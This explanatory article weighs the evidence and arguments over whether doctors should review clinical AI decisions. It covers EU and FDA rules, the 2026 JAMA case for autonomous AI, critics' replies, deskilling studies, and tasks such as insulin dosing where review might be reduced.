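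Such records would show that a procedure exists and that people follow it, but a doctor can follow it perfectly and still accept most of the AI's mistakes. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which a regulator could interpret as requiring tests with real users. However, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or expressly requires the hospital to measure how many they do catch.

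The European Parliament and Council also softened the training duty, which already applies. Organizations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Parliament and Council argued that strict obligations don't suit every organization and burden smaller ones most. That argument is fair for a small firm with a scheduling tool, but much less convincing for a hospital whose staff check diagnoses.

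The American test has a similar weakness. It concerns what the software enables a doctor to do, and the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. Software that passes the test is not regulated as a device, partly because a doctor is supposed to review its advice. Qazi's physicians could review the advice and had more than 12 minutes per case, but they still did worse when it was flawed. However, the rules also cover simple reminders and drug interaction warnings, and a trial of every such product would be excessive. Qazi's trial also did not test the full information about data and validation that the FDA recommends.

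To measure oversight directly, a hospital would have to count how many of an AI's errors its doctors corrected. If the AI is wrong once in 50 cases, collecting 50 errors would take about 2,500 cases with confirmed diagnoses. Small hospitals could pool their results. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and could recommend such a count for tools whose mistakes can be fatal.

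## Whether human oversight improves results

Letting doctors overrule an AI system can produce worse results than leaving the system alone. In the August 2026 *JAMA* article that challenged the AMA's position, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla argue that this will soon be normal for several of medicine's main tasks. Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Baker-Butler is a research fellow. Vinod Khosla is an investor, and his son Neal runs a healthcare company.

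### The case against routine review

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the argument, which has three main steps:

1. Language models already outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people using AI, because they sometimes overrule it when it is right.
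3. Models will keep improving, while physicians who rely on them may lose skill.

The authors conclude that autonomous AI, which acts without a doctor approving each decision, will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. The first two steps are claims about existing evidence, but the 2030 date is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and hospitals may not use it by then. epocrates points out that there is no payment category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability rules are based on the assumption that a person is supervising.

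Three of the four authors have financial interests in the field. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, the virtual primary care company that Neal Khosla runs. Emanuel is a venture partner at the investment firm Oak HC/FT, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he wants every such article to appear with a rebuttal by someone who doesn't. These interests are a good reason to check whether the authors chose favourable studies, but they don't change what those studies found. They also don't all favour the article's conclusion. Vinod Khosla's separate essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, discloses his investment in a start-up where doctors supervise AI assistants, the arrangement that the *JAMA* article expects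 AI alone to surpass.

### AI alone against doctors alone

The *JAMA* article cites the first three comparisons in the table, among others. The source for the fourth, a 2026 study in *Nature*, is *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece by a hospital physician in India.

| System | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE | Favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint, 159 simulated consultations | 97% | 50% |
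| OpenAI's o3 | Correct diagnosis listed first, complex cases | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of 302 |
| Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator | Correct diagnosis, 56 difficult cases | About four times the physicians' rate | – |
| MIRA | Correct diagnosis, 311 cases with simulated records | 87.8% | 78.1% |

Some of these gaps are too large to dismiss. The physicians compared with o3 saw only some of its cases, but that is unlikely to explain a 44-percentage-point difference. Microsoft's comparison is less fair, because its physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

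A bigger problem is that someone usually prepares the case before the AI sees it, sometimes even when the patients are real. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that OpenAI's o1 did better than two doctors on newly arrived emergency patients, using notes that hospital staff had written.

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies behind the *JAMA* article were not done in real-world medicine, so its case "remains unproven". *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that recent results show rapid progress in clinical reasoning but don't establish that AI is safe or effective in real care. The *JAMA* article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and that physicians have matched or beaten AI in a few studies since 2024, for instance in diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation. The first step of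 its argument is therefore well supported for diagnosing prepared cases, but much less so for treating patients.

### Better than the doctor, or better than both

The second step relies mainly on two reviews. A 2024 review combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made results significantly worse than the AI achieved alone. A 2025 review covered 52 clinical studies. Clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to Hindustan Times, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

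Doctors can do better with AI than on their own and still do worse than the AI alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians gained seven points by consulting GPT-4 after giving their own answers, but still scored five points lower than GPT-4 alone. If GPT-4 had scored ten points lower, the same gain would have put the physicians ahead of both GPT-4 and their own unaided work.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) describes results like these as contradicting the "fundamental theorem of informatics". But the theorem, as Charles Friedman stated it in 2009, compares a person using a computer with the same person working without one. It can therefore be true even when the computer alone does better than the person does with or without it.

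The relevant comparison depends on the decision. A hospital considering buying an AI tool for its doctors needs to know whether they do better with it than without it. The seven-point gain doesn't help a hospital decide whether to remove the doctor, because that requires comparing the team with the AI alone.

The finding that fewer than half of the teams beat both the doctor and the AI is also weaker evidence against teams than it sounds. If the doctor, the AI and the team were equally accurate, the team would come first by chance only about a third of the time. And when a team did not come first, the better member may have been the doctor.

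The best-known example of a team doing worse than its AI is the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using it. The trial tested 50 physicians in late 2023, with a model that developers have since replaced. The researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians had to write their own. In Everett's trial about a year later, physicians who consulted a customized GPT-4 from the start scored only two points below the AI. The trials used different cases, so this doesn't prove that doctors had improved, but it suggests the gap depends partly on how they use the AI.

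In both trials, a physician made the final decision in every case. A hospital could instead send doctors only the cases in which they tend to do better than the AI, as CoDoC did with mammograms. The trials are therefore stronger evidence against having a doctor review every case than against involving doctors at all.

### How accurate AI makes overruling risky

The *JAMA* article attributes the harm from human review partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. It reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Doctors also make the opposite mistake, accepting a computer's wrong advice because of automation bias.

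In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own, he says, and the better the AI is, the more likely an override is to be a mistake. Suppose a doctor reviews 10,000 cases and corrects half of the AI's errors. The table shows how many correct answers she can overrule before she does more harm than good, counting all errors equally.

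| AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Errors she corrects | Limit on wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 of 9,000 correct answers (1 in 18) |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 50 of 9,900 (1 in 198) |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 9,990 (1 in 1,998) |

Few doctors could meet the last standard, so Emanuel's arithmetic is right. But the 99.9% figure is hypothetical. At MIRA's 87.8% accuracy, the same doctor would improve results if she overruled fewer than about 1 in 14 correct answers.

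The limit is looser when the errors she corrects are more serious than those she introduces. If they are 20 times as serious, the limit is about 1 in 100 even at 99.9% accuracy. Reviewing every case may still be a poor use of her time, since she would read 2,000 cases for each error she corrected.

The *JAMA* paper draws a parallel with chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and, by 2017, computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers. The parallel works for tasks with complete information and a clear result. A chess program has the full position, but a medical AI has only what someone has recorded or the patient has mentioned, and a doctor may be able to supply the missing information.

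### Wachter and the doorman

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees with much of this. In a passage that Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote, he accepts that AI given "a curated set of facts" will often outperform doctors, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) also expects that AI will eventually learn to put together an accurate account of a messy case. But he finds the *JAMA* argument too optimistic about technology because it leaves out what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments.

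He illustrates this with what he calls the doorman fallacy. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains that people expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but doormen also accept parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them. Similarly, physicians tell patients that they are dying, or help them decide which treatment they want.

In a reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that keeping a physician in the loop may kill people, unlike keeping a doorman. They compare keeping the physician to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. They add that American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that are inappropriate for them under guidelines.

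Those figures show that medicine without AI is not a safe default, but not that AI alone would do better. The comparison with cars assumes that it would, even though nobody has comparable figures for patients treated by autonomous AI. Emanuel himself told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, and that researchers need those data for a comparison.

The doorman argument is a convincing reason to keep people in medicine, but not to have them check every diagnosis. A doctor can explain a bad prognosis without having reviewed the scan herself. Prasad adds that the person who comforts a cancer patient could be a nurse with a good bedside manner rather than an oncologist.

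### Can AI get the facts from a patient?

Wachter also doubts that patients can tell an AI what it needs to know. He cites the experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public using chatbots identified conditions far less often than the chatbots did when given full descriptions.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler call this a bad study because the participants were describing someone else's illness. A participant who read about the worst headache of someone's life might type "bad headache", but a person who had that headache wouldn't. This is a fair objection, though the study could also have overestimated how well real patients describe their symptoms. The participants had a clear written description, while a real patient may be confused or in pain and doesn't know which symptoms matter.

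In reply, they point to AMIE, which physicians rated better than doctors at taking a medical history (85% favourable ratings against 50%) and at asking about medication (68% against 45%). But AMIE's patients were actors who, like Bean's participants, were describing illnesses they didn't have. If that makes Bean's results unreliable, it must also weaken AMIE's.

Their other example is stronger, because the patients were real. Zeltzer and colleagues studied 461 visits to an American virtual clinic, in which an AI questioned patients by chat and suggested treatment before a physician saw them. Expert reviewers rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians'. Emanuel and Baker-Butler take this as evidence that AI alone did better than doctors who had its advice. However, Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the physicians looked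 at that advice, and that the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. The study covered only a few kinds of complaint, and only visits in which the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation. The result is promising for simple complaints, but it can't show that a doctor's review made the AI's care worse.

### The American Medical Association's objections

John Whyte of the AMA objects that many of the studies in the *JAMA* article are unblinded simulations, and that some don't support its conclusion. According to TecnoAndroid, Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and the forecast looks four years ahead. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it doesn't answer Whyte's objection to the present evidence, since better models won't make simulations more like clinical practice.

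The AMA also published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society in August. It leaves physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's "circumstances, preferences, and goals", a phrase Southwick quotes. In *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the physicians Parsons and Rodman defend a similar position, though they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that an AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for an outcome, however accurate it becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

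The argument for human oversight based on responsibility would hold even if review made decisions slightly less accurate. It matters most when the right treatment depends on what the patient wants. Two people with the same cancer may reasonably choose differently between surgery and watchful waiting, and an accuracy score can't settle which choice is right. But responsibility doesn't always require checking each decision. A doctor can be responsible for a system without seeing its individual answers, provided she can set its limits and stop it.

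### Better diagnoses without better outcomes

As with cancer screening, greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that patients do better. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, draws a similar caution from decades of research on improving healthcare. He refers to Donabedian's triad, a standard framework that assesses healthcare by its structure, processes and outcomes. A correct diagnosis is part of the process.

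In a 2026 trial in Kenya, AI improved diagnoses but didn't significantly reduce treatment failure, Hindustan Times reports. There are several possible reasons. Some illnesses get better whatever the diagnosis, and others get the same treatment under two different diagnoses. A patient may also be unable to afford the right drug.

The trial may also have missed a small benefit. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, AI reduces wrong diagnoses from 200 to 150. If 25 of the 50 patients with corrected diagnoses then get different treatment, and this prevents failure in 5 of them, failures might fall from 100 to 95. A trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop from 10% to 9.5%. A non-significant result therefore doesn't prove that AI had no effect on patients' health. But a better diagnostic score, whether in the *JAMA* study or in a hospital that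 adds AI to a doctor's work, doesn't necessarily mean better care.

### Does using AI make doctors less skilled?

The third step of the *JAMA* argument includes the claim that doctors lose skill as they come to rely on AI. The best-known evidence for this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps, but they continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

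The fall in detection could also have causes other than loss of skill. The two periods had different patients, and the later ones may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those done with AI, so doctors may have been more hurried. In that period they found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, still below the 28.4% they had achieved without it in the earlier period. AI usually increases detection, so something besides the doctors' unaided skill had probably changed.

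Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have become used to the AI's prompts and searched less carefully without them. Patients would be harmed either way, but that habit might be easier to correct than a lost skill.

A 2026 Norwegian study of 13 doctors found no clear change. A study that small could easily miss a moderate loss of skill, so it doesn't refute the Polish study. The evidence so far makes such a loss a plausible risk, but the *JAMA* paper presents it as better established than it is.

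Doctors who lose skill would become worse at correcting AI, which would strengthen the case against routine review. But their hospital would also have fewer people able to notice when the AI starts to fail, or to take over from it. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. Whyte also worries that trainees who don't learn to take a history and examine a patient may not learn later. A hospital could have its doctors handle some cases without AI and record their results, which would give them practice and show whether their skill is declining.

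### Insulin doses without a doctor's approval

In 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a system that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. It can also withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help. Like an automated insulin pump, it acts with limited autonomy, within targets and limits that clinicians set.

Waiting for approval can be harmful when a patient's insulin dose needs adjusting. People with type 2 diabetes often start on a low dose and increase it in small steps until their blood sugar reaches the target. Suppose a patient starts on 10 units a day, needs 30, and can safely go up by 2 units at a time, so she needs ten increases. If software can approve one every three days, she reaches the right dose in 30 days. If she has to wait for an appointment every two weeks, it takes 20 weeks, and her blood sugar is too high for most of that time. The software can help her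 by applying the doctor's rule more often, even if its judgement is no better than the doctor's.

A 2023 randomized trial cited in the *JAMA* article suggests that the benefit is real. Patients who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those receiving standard care. The trial lasted eight weeks, so at least half of the standard-care group had not reached their optimal dose when it ended.

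The trial had only 32 patients, 16 of whom used the AI, which is far too few to establish safety. Even if none of the 16 had a dangerous drop in blood sugar, the true rate could be as high as 17%. The trial also can't show whether an AI could manage the rest of a diabetic patient's care, because deciding that someone should start insulin, or that her weight loss has another cause, is a different task from adjusting a dose.

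### Which tasks could need less review

The insulin example suggests when a hospital could reasonably stop reviewing individual decisions. The patient measures her blood sugar regularly, so an error soon becomes visible. Most errors are small and reversible, and a maximum dose prevents the worst ones. A reviewer would also add delay, which can harm the patient.

Renewing a prescription for a drug that a patient has taken safely for years might qualify as well, if the system refers anyone with new symptoms, a new drug or an abnormal blood test to a doctor. Neal Khosla expects regulators to let AI prescribe within the next few years, according to TecnoAndroid, though his company's medical team still handles prescriptions and complicated cases. The MASAI trial supports using one radiologist instead of two for most screening mammograms, but it didn't test screening without a radiologist.

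Using AI alone is much harder to justify in emergency triage. A patient wrongly told to stay at home may die before anyone discovers the error, and no safeguard such as a dose limit can contain the harm. Withdrawing life support is harder still, because it is irreversible and a wrong prediction of death can lead to the death of a patient who would have survived. For these decisions, a hospital would need trials showing that patients do better under AI alone, and even then it might want a doctor to decide with the family.

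The choice also depends on what other care is available. Where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, an imperfect AI may be better than no care. But Hindustan Times warns against giving AI-only care to people who can't afford a doctor, and calls for systems to be tested on Indian patients before they take on more clinical work. Without such tests, poorer patients would bear most of the risk from undiscovered failures.

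Even a system that deserves this kind of autonomy will make mistakes. MIRA did better than the physicians but was still wrong in about one case in eight. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 220 of 1,000 patients and an AI misdiagnoses 120, with 60 patients in both groups. Replacing the doctors with the AI would correct the diagnoses of 160 patients, but 60 others would be misdiagnosed where a doctor would have been right. The change is worthwhile on average if the errors are about equally serious, but those 60 patients still need a way to reach a doctor who is willing to doubt the AI's answer.
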